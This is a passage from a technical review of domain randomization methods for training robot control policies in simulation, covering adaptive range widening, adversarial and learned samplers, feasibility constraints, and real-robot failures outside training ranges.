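When a boundary is too hard, ADR moves it back but keeps the current policy. The policy may have become worse by then, because it has been learning from episodes in which it mostly fell over or dropped things. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restores both the policy and the range.

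HORIZON trains four-legged robots to walk and sorts the simulator parameters into seven groups: actuation, mass, disturbances, contact, inertia, centre of mass and initial state. It widens one group at a time, trains the policy on the wider range for a while, and then checks four conditions:

- Episodes last at least 85% of the maximum length on average.
- The robot follows its speed commands with an error of no more than 0.5.
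- In the worlds of the last saved version, the error has grown by no more than 5%.
- In those same worlds, the return has fallen by no more than 5%.

If the policy meets all four, HORIZON saves it together with the new range. If not, HORIZON reloads the last saved version and tries a smaller expansion, 40% of the way from the last successful value to the one that failed. For example, if the policy succeeds with a mass of up to 2.0 times the default but fails at 3.0, HORIZON tries 2.4 next.

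The last two conditions check that the policy hasn't lost earlier skills. To test whether these conditions help, Bai and colleagues looked back at about 1,500 attempted expansions from 65 training runs. When the policy met all four conditions, the range widened further over the next three attempts in 86% of cases, compared with 56% when it met only the first two, even though episodes in the second group were slightly longer on average. A robot that stays upright in harder worlds may have become worse in easier ones, and ADR has no separate test for this.

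Without the rollback, the policy could not reliably stay upright under the hardest conditions. Training on the full ranges from the start also failed, which adds evidence from a different kind of robot to support OpenAI's finding about gradual widening. Rollback also let HORIZON return to ranges that had failed earlier. Its first attempt to widen the actuation ranges failed after about 4,500 training iterations, but it later succeeded with much wider ones.

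Bai and colleagues set the limits by hand and report that training widened the ranges 46% of the way to them for actuation, 55% for disturbances and 43% for centre of mass. Near-nominal ranges cover only 3 to 4% of the same distances. These percentages depend heavily on the limits, which are extreme. The limit is five times the default for mass and a 30 cm shift for the centre of mass.

HORIZON also provides evidence about which parameters to randomize. Bai and colleagues trained some policies with all seven parameter groups randomized and others with only four (actuation, mass, disturbances and centre of mass). They tested both in simulation, with all seven groups shifted beyond realistic values at once. Averaged over five training runs each, the policies trained on four groups succeeded 36.8% of the time and those trained on seven succeeded 28.1% of the time.

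Leaving a group out of training did lower success when only that group was shifted. When the shifted group was contact, policies trained on seven groups succeeded 98.5% of the time and those trained on four succeeded 94.5% of the time. Randomizing more parameters improved performance on the added ones but left less practice on the hardest ones. The main test may also have favored the four-group policies, because Bai and colleagues had used similar tests to select the four groups. In later tests on other combinations, training on all seven sometimes did slightly better.

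One baseline in Bai and colleagues' paper, which scored 14.7% on the main test, could easily be mistaken for OpenAI's ADR. They cite active domain randomization, which learns which parts of fixed ranges to sample more often, but they describe a method that widens the ranges. The score is therefore not clear evidence about either method.

### DeXtreme and ADEPT: ADR as a ladder

ADR has remained in use for robot hands. DeXtreme (2022) used it for a hand that turns objects. *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for robot arms with many-fingered hands, cites both OpenAI's paper and DeXtreme for ADR, but its version works quite differently from OpenAI's.

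ADEPT has a single difficulty level for the whole simulator, from 0 to 50. The designer chooses an easy and a hard setting for each parameter, and all the parameters move together from easy to hard as the level rises. The level rises by one whenever the policy's recent success rate exceeds 40%. ADEPT doesn't test the boundaries of individual ranges, and a range can't grow beyond its hard setting.

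Some of these settings are single values that change during training. While the hand learns to pick up and turn simple shapes, gravity increases from 0 to its normal 9.81 m/s². Weightlessness makes the objects easier to handle at first, but the finished policy isn't expected to work without gravity. In OpenAI's version, a gravity of 6 m/s² stayed in the training distribution once ADR had reached it. A policy described as trained with ADR may therefore have trained on a wide range of gravity or finished its training at a single value.

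The hard settings also include ordinary randomization ranges, such as 0.5 to 3 times an object's nominal mass and 0.5 to 1.2 for its static friction. Lee and colleagues chose these end points in advance, so the end points can reflect what the robot needs. Training determines only whether and how quickly the policy reaches them.

Widening the ranges gradually didn't help when a policy had no workable way to start the task or lost what it had already learned. On a task where the hand has to pick up a peg and insert it into a hole, most of the ten policies trained from scratch stalled well below level 6. Lee and colleagues had more success starting with a policy that could already handle simple objects. They copied its behavior into a new network, let the critic adjust to the new task, and then continued training from level 20 with much smaller updates. All five runs reached level 50, in about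 20 hours on average. With updates 100 times larger, all five runs collapsed at level 20.

On real robots, a policy using cameras inserted the most difficult peg in 3 of 10 attempts, and one that also used fingertip touch sensors did so in 8 of 10. Lee and colleagues did not compare ADR with fixed ranges, so these results don't show how much the ladder contributed. The ladder does have a practical advantage over OpenAI's version because if training stalls at level 30, the designer can see immediately that the policy has not reached the conditions it was meant to handle.

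## Searching the ranges for the hardest cases

Automatic widening determines how far a range extends, but not how often training samples each part of it. Most schemes sample uniformly, which is also a design decision, even though it looks neutral.

The robot that has to slide a puck 1 m with a single push trains on floors with friction between 0.2 and 0.6. With uniform draws, a quarter of the training floors have friction below 0.3, and the best push is the one that would be exact at a friction of 0.330. If half of the floors were below 0.3, that value would fall to 0.286, even though the range stayed the same. The puck would then overshoot by 43 cm instead of 65 cm on the slipperiest floor, but stop 28 cm short instead of 18 cm at a friction of 0.4.

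The scale matters too, as it did for joint damping. A braking robot's stopping distance is proportional to $1/\mu$, so if friction is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, only 20% of draws give stopping distances in the upper half of their range.

Dangerous combinations are rarer still. Suppose a robot fails only when four parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Uniform sampling produces that combination once in 10,000 episodes, so those failures barely lower the average return.

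### Average, worst fraction and worst case

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes the average return, but a designer who cares more about the bad cases can change the objective. In the table, $Q_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the return that the policy reaches or falls below in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its worlds.

| Objective | What training maximizes |
|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$ |
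| Worst fraction (CVaR) | $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi) \mid J(\theta, \xi) \le Q_\varepsilon(\theta)\right]$ |
| Worst case | $\min_{\xi} J(\theta, \xi)$ |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst case.

The three objectives can favor three different policies. The next table gives invented returns for a delivery robot on ten equally common floors.

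| Policy | Slipperiest floor | Second slipperiest | Each of the other eight | Average | Worst fifth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 20 | 100 | **82** | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 40 | 70 | 80 | 75 | **55** | 40 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Moderate lowers average return by 7 points but adds 45 points on the worst fifth. Cautious lowers average return by another 25 points, and its only gain is 10 points on a single floor.

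The average and CVaR depend on how often each floor occurs, whereas the worst case depends only on which floors can occur. For the puck, the push with the smallest worst-case error is 0.30, which misses by 50 cm at both ends of the range. This is true regardless of how the draws are distributed between those ends. Under a worst-case objective, an end point carelessly copied from another project can therefore determine the policy.

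### Training only on the worst episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains on hard cases by discarding the easy ones. In each iteration, the simulator draws a batch of worlds and the policy runs an episode in each. The algorithm then updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it trains on the worst 10% of episodes and uses the rest only to identify them. There is no adversary, and the sampling distribution doesn't change.

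It also selects episodes rather than worlds, so an unlucky stumble on an easy floor can count as a hard case. Using a small $\varepsilon$ from the start made learning unstable, because the underlying algorithm learns by making successful actions more likely, and a batch of failures contains few of those. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first few iterations before switching to the worst ones.

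They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained with a torso mass of exactly 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. An EPOpt policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trained on masses from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, succeeded at almost every mass they tried, with hardly any loss of performance. But only the EPOpt policy trained on varied masses, so most of the gain could have come from ordinary randomization rather than from training on the hardest cases.

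### Active domain randomization

EPOpt finds hard worlds only when random sampling happens to produce them, whereas active domain randomization learns which parts of the ranges to sample. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) motivate the method in *Active Domain Randomization* with LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. They randomized the strength of its main engine between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained uniformly on all of it, which means that many of the uniform samples taught the policy little.

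In that example a person picked out the hard region by hand. With eight interacting parameters nobody can, so the method trains a set of small networks, called particles, to find it:

1. Each particle moves a short distance through the randomization ranges and proposes a new setting of the parameters.
2. The policy runs one episode in the proposed world and one in a reference world, where every parameter has its default value.
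3. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two kinds of episode apart, estimates from each step (state, action and next state) how likely it is that the episode came from the randomized world.
4. The particle's reward is the logarithm of that estimate. If the discriminator is 90% sure, the reward is −0.11, and if it can only guess, the reward is −0.69.
5. The policy trains on the randomized episodes. The particles and the discriminator then learn from the results.

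The particles therefore drift towards settings where the policy behaves differently than it does in the reference world. Once the policy learns to handle those settings, its episodes should look more like the reference ones, so the particles' reward should fall and they should move on. An extra term in their training pushes the particles apart so that they don't all converge on the same settings.

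A difference in behavior is only a proxy for difficulty. When the right action depends on the parameter, as it does with friction, even a perfect policy should behave differently as the parameter changes. The discriminator also takes each next state as input, so it could detect a stronger engine from the physics alone, no matter how well the policy lands.

In the lander experiment, the proxy worked well. The particles sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000, and then moved to weak ones. The final policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the handpicked range, while the policy trained with uniform sampling failed with weak engines.

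Mehta and colleagues then tried an arm that pushes a puck, varying the puck's friction and damping between 0.67 and 1.0 times their defaults. The puck kept sliding after contact in only a quarter of these worlds, and this sliding makes the task harder. The particles sampled that quarter more often, and the resulting policy beat the one trained with uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions.

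They also ran policies on a real hobby-sized arm, the Poppy Ergo Jr., in a reaching task and a pushing task. For each method and each setting of motor torque or puck friction, they tested five policies on 25 goals, for 125 attempts. Active domain randomization did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less. The smaller spread matters to a team that can train only one policy. But each set of 125 attempts came from only five training runs, so it is weaker evidence of the method's reliability than attempts from 125 separately trained policies would be.

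### Adversaries that push the robot

An adversary can also intervene during the episode. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), a second policy applies forces to chosen points on the robot at every time step. For the two-legged Walker, it controls a force on each foot. It observes the same state as the robot's policy, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies take turns learning while the other is held fixed.

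The idea is that a modelling error acts much like an unexpected force. Extra friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion at each point of contact. A policy that withstands every push up to some limit may therefore also withstand a wrong friction coefficient, even if nobody randomized friction. The designer sets the adversary's maximum force, which plays a similar role to $\varepsilon$, since raising it exposes the policy to worse cases during training.

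Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On four simulated tasks (running, swimming, hopping and walking), the adversarially trained policies received more reward on average than ordinary ones, even when nothing pushed them. Pinto and colleagues also report that these policies did better when the test robot's mass or friction differed from that in training.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found much less benefit from a single adversary. In their example, a robot walks east while the adversary blows wind from the north. The policy learns to lean into that wind and may topple when the wind stops or comes from the south.

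Training the robot and the adversary in alternation may not solve this. If the adversary in the puck task sets the friction to 0.2, the robot learns a push of 0.2. The adversary then does best by switching to 0.6, the robot learns a push of 0.6, and the adversary switches back. The two can repeat this cycle forever without reaching the compromise of 0.30.

Their remedy is to train the policy against several adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. Each adversary adds commands of up to a quarter of the maximum to the robot's motor commands, and again earns the negative of the robot's reward. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while policies trained against three held up against those as well.

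The table gives the average reward on a grid of masses and frictions, over ten training runs. Only the uniformly randomized policies had trained on varied mass and friction, and their training ranges were the same as the grid's.

| Robot | No adversary | Uniform randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1182 | 2662 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
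| Half-Cheetah | 5659 | 3864 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Ant | 6336 | 6743 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |

A single adversary hardly changed the results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's team did better because they chose by hand where the forces acted. Training against several adversaries helped, but on two of the three robots it did not match uniform randomization over the right ranges. A designer who knows which parameters vary should probably randomize them before trying adversaries.

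The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, is the exception. Training with randomization gave a worse policy than training without it. The randomized policy did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere, and Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame the average objective for allowing that tradeoff. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained without randomization had a higher average on the same grid, and training with randomization failed to find one as good. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization gave the most robust policy.

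### When the hardest world is impossible

If the ranges include simulation settings where the robot can't succeed, an adversary rewarded when the robot fails will choose them. The policy learns nothing from those settings because no action changes the outcome.

If we replace one of the eight ordinary floors in the ten-floor example with a floor on which every policy scores 0, Fast still has the best average, at 72. The worst case is now 0 for all three policies, so the worst-case objective can no longer distinguish between them. On the worst fifth of floors, Cautious (25) overtakes Moderate (20) as the best policy. An adversary would pick the impossible floor in every episode.

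In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the effect in a small grid surrounded by lava. The robot loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it reaches a goal it can't see. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary can hide the goal anywhere, including in the lava. It always chose the lava, and the policy learned to step into it immediately. This was rational, because searching for 20 steps without finding the goal would lose 20 points.

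Uniform sampling produced the same behavior, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

Active domain randomization had this problem even though it doesn't reward failure directly. In Mehta and colleagues' first lander experiments, the engine strength ranged from 6 to 20, and below about 8 the lander nearly always hit the ground too fast. The particles concentrated in that region, and the policy degenerated. But the uneven sampling showed them the bad range before anyone tried the policy on hardware, and they raised the lower end to 8.

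### Feasibility and regret

Correcting the range by hand works for one parameter. With many, the impossible region may be an awkward shape that no set of end points can cut out. Lanier and colleagues instead restrict the adversary to worlds that some policy can solve. A world is feasible if the best policy for it would earn at least $\lambda$, a threshold chosen by the designer:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda} = \left\{\xi : \max_{\theta'} J(\theta', \xi) \ge \lambda\right\}.$$

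The adversary's reward inside this set is still the negative of the robot's return, but the adversary receives a large penalty for leaving the set (500 points in one example).

PAIRED, published by Dennis and co-authors in 2020, avoids impossible worlds by rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy actually earns:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \xi) = \max_{\theta'} J(\theta', \xi) - J(\theta, \xi).$$

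If no policy can succeed in a world, the best possible return there is as poor as the policy's own, so the regret is about zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that world. Using regret requires no threshold, but the adversary then picks different worlds, as these invented numbers show.

| World | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
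| Hard | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Easy | 100 | 60 | 40 |

An adversary rewarded for low returns picks the impossible world. With $\lambda = 40$, the feasibility rule makes it pick the hard world instead. An adversary rewarded for regret picks the easy world, where the policy has the most room to improve. Regret therefore suits training a broadly capable policy, while the feasibility rule suits cases where the policy needs a minimum level of performance in every solvable world.

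In the lava grid, the feasibility method had the best worst-case score over the goals outside the lava. The regret method produced mostly sensible goals, but not in the mixture that would best prepare the policy for the hardest ones. Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated walking and running robots, with an adversary that chose the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. An unrestricted adversary consistently ruined training. The feasibility method did well at every threshold, while uniform sampling and regret did well only at some.

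Both approaches require an estimate of the best possible return. Lanier and colleagues get this estimate by training a separate policy for every candidate world. If that training stops too early, a hard but solvable world looks infeasible and drops out of the search. Under regret, the robot seems to have little to gain there. Both errors tend to remove the worlds that the search was meant to find.

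The computation required also limits the method. The adversary picks candidates at random instead of learning where to look, and in the walking tests it chose only two numbers. To check which worlds were feasible, Lanier and colleagues arranged values of those two numbers in an 11-by-11 grid and trained seven policies at each point, or 847 for each robot.

A subtler limit is that each of these extra policies trains in only one world, so it can learn that world's hidden parameters. In the single-push task, every floor passes this feasibility test because a policy trained at a friction of 0.2 learns a push that works at that friction, but no single push works on all the floors. The test rules out worlds that are impossible by themselves but doesn't show that one policy can handle all the rest.

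### Samplers that learn the solvable region

Some methods start with ranges that are deliberately too wide and learn which parts to use. One is LSDR, introduced in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019). It shifts the sampling distribution towards worlds with high returns, while a penalty keeps the distribution from moving too far from the original ranges. The table compares some starting ranges with the ranges LSDR learned, with one parameter varied at a time.

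| Robot and parameter | Starting range | Learned range |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, torso size | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0015 to 0.09 |
| Hopper, density | 10 to 5000 | 400 to 4000 |
| Hopper, friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 |
| Half-Cheetah, torso size | −0.1 to 2.0 | 0.055 to 0.52 |
| Half-Cheetah, friction | −3 to 10 | 0.65 to 4.39 |

LSDR removed the negative torso sizes even though no rule excluded them, but it kept negative friction for Hopper, which no real floor has. This kind of search can show what a policy can do in the simulator, but not what is physically possible.

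The learned range also depends on the training objective. When Mozifian and colleagues trained Hopper policies on the worst 10% of episodes, as in EPOpt, the upper end of the learned range for torso size rose from about 0.09 to about 0.14. Their policies received the simulator parameters as inputs, so these ranges may be wider than a policy without that information could handle.

LSDR's version for several parameters uses a normal distribution, which has a single peak, and ADR uses a box. Neither can match a solvable region with a hole in it, or one where a heavy object is manageable only if it isn't also slippery. GoFlow, presented by Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, uses a normalizing flow instead. This is a neural network that reshapes simple random numbers $z$ into parameter settings $\xi = f(z)$ through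 a series of reversible steps. Where the network stretches the space, the probability thins out by the same factor, so the computer can calculate the density exactly:

$$\log p(\xi) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

GoFlow chooses the distribution and the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] + \alpha \mathcal{H}(p) - \beta D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p\right).$$

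The first term rewards high returns, the second rewards variety, and the third keeps the distribution from changing too quickly. For a fixed policy and without the third term, the best distribution is proportional to $e^{J(\theta,\xi)/\alpha}$. Training then samples a world twice as often as one whose return is lower by $0.69\alpha$. GoFlow therefore favors worlds where the policy already does well, although Curtis and colleagues describe it as discovering challenging environments. The distribution widens because of the variety term, much as in DORAEMON.

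This preference shows up in their results. They measured both coverage (the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn worlds in which the policy passes a reward threshold) and the mean reward in the worst tenth of worlds.

| Task | Coverage, uniform | Coverage, GoFlow | Worst tenth, uniform | Worst tenth, GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 6.0% | 13.8% | −920 | −821 |
| Ant | 1.4% | 5.6% | 362 | 198 |
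| Quadcopter | 0.0% | 1.0% | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Quadruped | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| Humanoid | 19.5% | 27.4% | 657 | 377 |
| Gear insertion | 0.0% | 3.5% | 8.6 | 14.2 |

GoFlow had the highest average coverage on every task, ahead of LSDR, ADR and DORAEMON, though its lead over uniform sampling on the humanoid is within the noise. In the worst tenth of worlds, it did worse than uniform sampling on the ant, the quadruped and the humanoid. This matters less if those worlds are impossible, and they may well be, because Curtis and colleagues deliberately made the ranges very wide, with a body mass from 0 to 200 for the quadruped. Coverage was below 30% everywhere, so none of these policies was ready for the ranges as written.

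In gear-insertion tests on a real robot arm, with the grip shifted at random by up to 1 cm, GoFlow succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, uniform randomization in 6, and the other three learned samplers in 5 each. If GoFlow and uniform randomization were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about 30% of the time.

Unlike the original list of ranges, the learned distribution can also show a designer which variations the policy tolerates. In the gear task, the simulator randomized the gear's position and rotation in the gripper. The flow came to spread across all the rotations but not all the positions, because only the position affects whether the gear goes in. The designer can infer that the policy tolerates any rotation in the range.

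*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) applies similar ideas to heating with NOMAD-RL, which adjusts a building's thermostat. NOMAD-RL's flow covers 25 parameters of the building and its heat pump, and favors settings with high return, physically plausible behavior and some novelty. The policy has memory, so it can adapt to a building it wasn't trained on.

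In simulation, NOMAD-RL cost 8.7% more to run than a policy trained on one fixed building when both controlled that building, but 51.4% less in a building with different dynamics. It still cost 46.6% more there than a conventional controller that had the second building's exact model. Boitel and Zhang didn't compare the flow with uniform randomization, so the results don't show how much the learned sampler contributed. Their plausibility test also penalizes buildings where a fixed thermostat setting leaves people uncomfortable, and these may be the buildings that most need a better controller.

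### What a search does to the listed ranges

A table entry such as "friction 0.2 to 0.8" could describe any method in this section, although the methods train quite different policies. If an adversary makes slippery floors common during training, even a policy with memory will tend to start cautiously on every floor, because it has learned to treat a floor as slippery until its observations indicate otherwise.

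Pruning changes the specification further. The delivery robot has to drive at 3 m/s and stop within 1 m, which is possible only where friction is above about 0.46. If the designer sets $\lambda$ to the return for that speed, the feasibility rule removes every floor below 0.46 from training, even though the table still lists 0.2 as the lower end and the building has slippery floors. To find the discrepancy, the designer has to save the parameter values used in training and plot them against the listed range.

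None of these methods can search a parameter that nobody listed. Pinto and colleagues' adversary comes closest, because a well-aimed push can imitate an effect missing from the simulator, but the designer still decides where it may push and how hard. A search over friction and mass would never have found the screw hole that caught OpenAI's block, because the simulated hand had no screw holes.

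## What happens outside the ranges

When OpenAI's block caught on the screw hole, the policy encountered an effect that the simulator did not contain. A policy can also encounter a parameter value outside its training range, or a combination of in-range values that never came up in training. A designer has to test for each of these separately.

### Three ways of being outside

Suppose a delivery robot trains with floor friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and payloads between 0 and 20 kg.

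| Way of being outside | Example |
|---|---|
| Value out of range | The floor has a friction of 0.3 |
| Combination not sampled | The floor has a friction of 0.42 and the payload is 19 kg, which never occurred together in training |
| Missing effect | The wheels sink into a thick carpet, but every simulated floor was hard |

A parameter with one fixed value has a range of zero width, so any other value is out of range.

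Training leaves some combinations of parameter values unsampled even when the simulator draws every parameter independently. Dividing each of ten ranges into five equal parts gives about 9.8 million combinations, and a million training episodes with one draw each can cover at most about a tenth of them. These gaps are often harmless because the policy has trained in similar simulated worlds, but they are more serious if the sampler systematically avoids part of the parameter space, as the learned samplers do. A parameter change during an episode can also be new to the policy, as when OpenAI redrew the cube simulator's parameters mid-trial.

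A missing effect is different because widening the ranges may not help at all. Take a robot joint with angle $q$, inertia $I$ and damping $c$, driven by a torque $\tau$. The simulator computes its motion from $I\ddot{q} + c\dot{q} = \tau$, where $\dot{q}$ is the joint's speed and $\ddot{q}$ its acceleration. The real joint has slightly different values, $I'$ and $c'$, and also some springiness $k$, so $I'\ddot{q} + c'\dot{q} + kq = \tau$. Rearranging gives

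$$I\ddot{q} + c\dot{q} = \tau - (I'-I)\ddot{q} - (c'-c)\dot{q} - kq.$$

The real joint therefore moves like the simulated one with three extra torques, which come from inertia, damping and a spring. Randomizing inertia and damping can reproduce the first two. No range for either can reproduce the spring torque, because it acts even when the joint is at rest and the other two are zero.

Cha and colleagues, who work on the TOCABI humanoid, derive the same result for a whole robot. Any change to the simulator's parameters is equivalent to an extra torque at the joints that depends on what the robot is doing, and the simulator's equations limit which extra torques these changes can produce. Cha and colleagues also list several motor effects that simplified actuator models miss, including torque that varies with rotor position.

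### Failures on real robots

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a policy's failure on a real robot to static friction, which was missing from the simulation. The team had randomized the usual joint parameters (inertia, damping, motor strength and controller gains). But static friction holds a joint in place until the torque exceeds a threshold, and none of those parameters has that effect. A small correction that would have moved the simulated joint might not have moved the real one. The team measured the static friction in the motors, added it to the randomization, and deployed the policy successfully.

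They had previously tried an actuator network, which learns from recordings of the real joints to predict the torque a motor will produce. With it, the robot could walk only on flat ground. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) had more success with an actuator network on a four-legged robot. Its training already randomized foot friction and body mass and applied random pushes, but the team reports having significant difficulties with transfer until they added the network.

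*HuMBLE* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that stumbled when the team first ran the final policy on it. The policy held the ankles stiffly, which caused no trouble in simulation. On the real robot, the feet often landed at slightly unexpected angles, and the ankles were too stiff to adjust. The team then randomized the terrain's roughness, starting halfway through the first stage of training so that the robot could first learn its style of movement on flat ground.

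In all three cases, the team fixed the problem by adding something to training, and none blamed a listed range for being too narrow. Failures caused by narrow ranges may be underreported, because a team that fixes one by changing a limit from 0.6 to 0.5 may not write about it.

If a policy is too far outside its training, it may fail before it produces the data needed to find the cause. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a simulator to match recordings of the real robot. The team tried it on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it walked backward. Since it always fell, they had no recordings of backward walking to match, and the method found no simulator changes that reproduced the fall. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator fell in the same way.

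### The same policy a year later

OpenAI's block-turning policy shows how a robot can drift away from the conditions its policy was trained for. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials of the unchanged 2018 policy on the robot hand they were using by then.

| | Successes in each of ten trials | Average on the real hand | Average in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 | 18.8 | 43.4 |
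| 2019 | 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 33.8 |

Ten trials per year are enough to show that performance probably changed. If the policy had been equally good in both years, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 to 2% of the time. But the size of the change is uncertain with so few trials, and the true drop in the average could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 successes.

Akkaya and colleagues presume that the policy did worse because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed. The new simulator can explain the lower simulated score, which comes from 500 trials. A trained policy doesn't use the simulator when it runs on the real hand, so the lower real score must come from the hand, its surroundings or the software that connects the hand to the policy.

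OpenAI had covered more of the hand's fingertips with rubber, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight, and started setting the motors' torque limits manually. The trials can't show which of these changes mattered, or separate their effects from those of ordinary wear.

The results can't show whether the new hand was outside the 2018 ranges. The extra rubber might have raised friction above 1.3 times its default, the upper end of the range. It might have changed how the fingertips grip an edge, which no parameter described. Or the new hand might have been inside the ranges, in a region where the policy had always done badly but its average performance didn't reveal it. To find out, OpenAI would have had to measure the new hand or reverse the changes one at a time.

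Another experiment from the same project supports the idea that effects missing from the simulator mattered on this hand. In the 2018 simulator, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this, and recalibrated the joints. On a simplified Rubik's cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 successes on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3, again over ten trials each. Because the new simulator included both changes, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tendons and how much from the recalibration.

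### A glove, straps and a blanket

In contrast, OpenAI's best cube policy kept working in conditions it had not been trained on. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied several of its fingers together with straps, and covered the hand and cube with a blanket. They also poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed multiple face rotations and cube flips in every case.

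This suggests that the policy could handle conditions outside its training ranges. A policy that depended on the exact shape and grip of bare fingers would probably have dropped the cube as soon as the hand wore a glove.

But Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes or say how many attempts there were. In ten ordinary trials with sensors in the cube, the same policy achieved between 5 and 50 successes, so "multiple" rotations and flips with a glove on could mean that the glove made no difference or that it removed most of the policy's ability.

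It is also unclear how far outside its training the policy was. A glove changes friction, which ADR had already varied widely. The straps and the pen resemble the disturbances from the random network in OpenAI's simulator. In simulation, the hand carried out

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}},$$

so with $\alpha = 0.2$, a fifth of each command came from the random network. A policy that has learned to work with distorted commands has some preparation for tied fingers, even if it has never trained with a strap.

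The team could have measured the glove's effect by running ten trials with the glove and ten without it, on the same scramble and the same day. Even then, they could have detected only a large drop in performance.

### Random torques in place of missing effects

Akkaya and colleagues also tried replacing the random networks with adversaries trained to make the policy fail, but the random networks led to better transfer between simulations. They think this is because random networks produce more varied disturbances.

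Cha and colleagues replace most of the usual randomization with random networks, and delay is the only parameter they still randomize. As in OpenAI's project, each episode has a new random network. At every step, the network receives the robot's current state and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 N·m for each joint, plus a force of up to 80 N on the body. Because the torques depend on the state, one network might resemble a sticky knee and another a springy ankle. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance, which the researchers found necessary for learning a proper gait.

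They compared this method with conventional randomization and with ERFI, an existing method that adds random torques unrelated to the robot's state. The table gives results from simulation.

| Test | Conventional | ERFI | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the conventional ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success within widened ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Average speed with springs in the joints (command: 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
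| Policies still walking after a minute on soft, rough ground | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first two rows come from Cha and colleagues' widened-gap test, in which 2,048 simulated robots walk for 20 seconds. They call the first row "in-distribution", which is true only for the conventional policy. The policy trained with random networks was never trained with varied friction or mass, yet it did better than the conventional policy within the conventional ranges. So a policy isn't necessarily fragile to a parameter that is missing from its list of ranges.

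The second row is harder to interpret. According to the text, the test widens every range by 10% and varies friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times nominal, "well outside training bounds". But the conventional policy trained on friction from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal, which includes all those values. In the appendix, the test range for friction is 0.4 to 1.85, and the joint controller's gains vary between 0.45 and 1.55 times their defaults, although the study's widest training range for those gains was only 0.85 to 1.15. The test was probably much harder in some parameters than "10%" suggests.

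A success rate for the whole widened range also averages over worlds inside and outside the original range. If friction is uniform between 0.4 and 1.85, 55% of the draws still fall in the original range of 0.6 to 1.4. The drop from 94.1% to 89.5% could come from a slight loss everywhere or a severe loss at one extreme, and only a breakdown by parameter value would show which.

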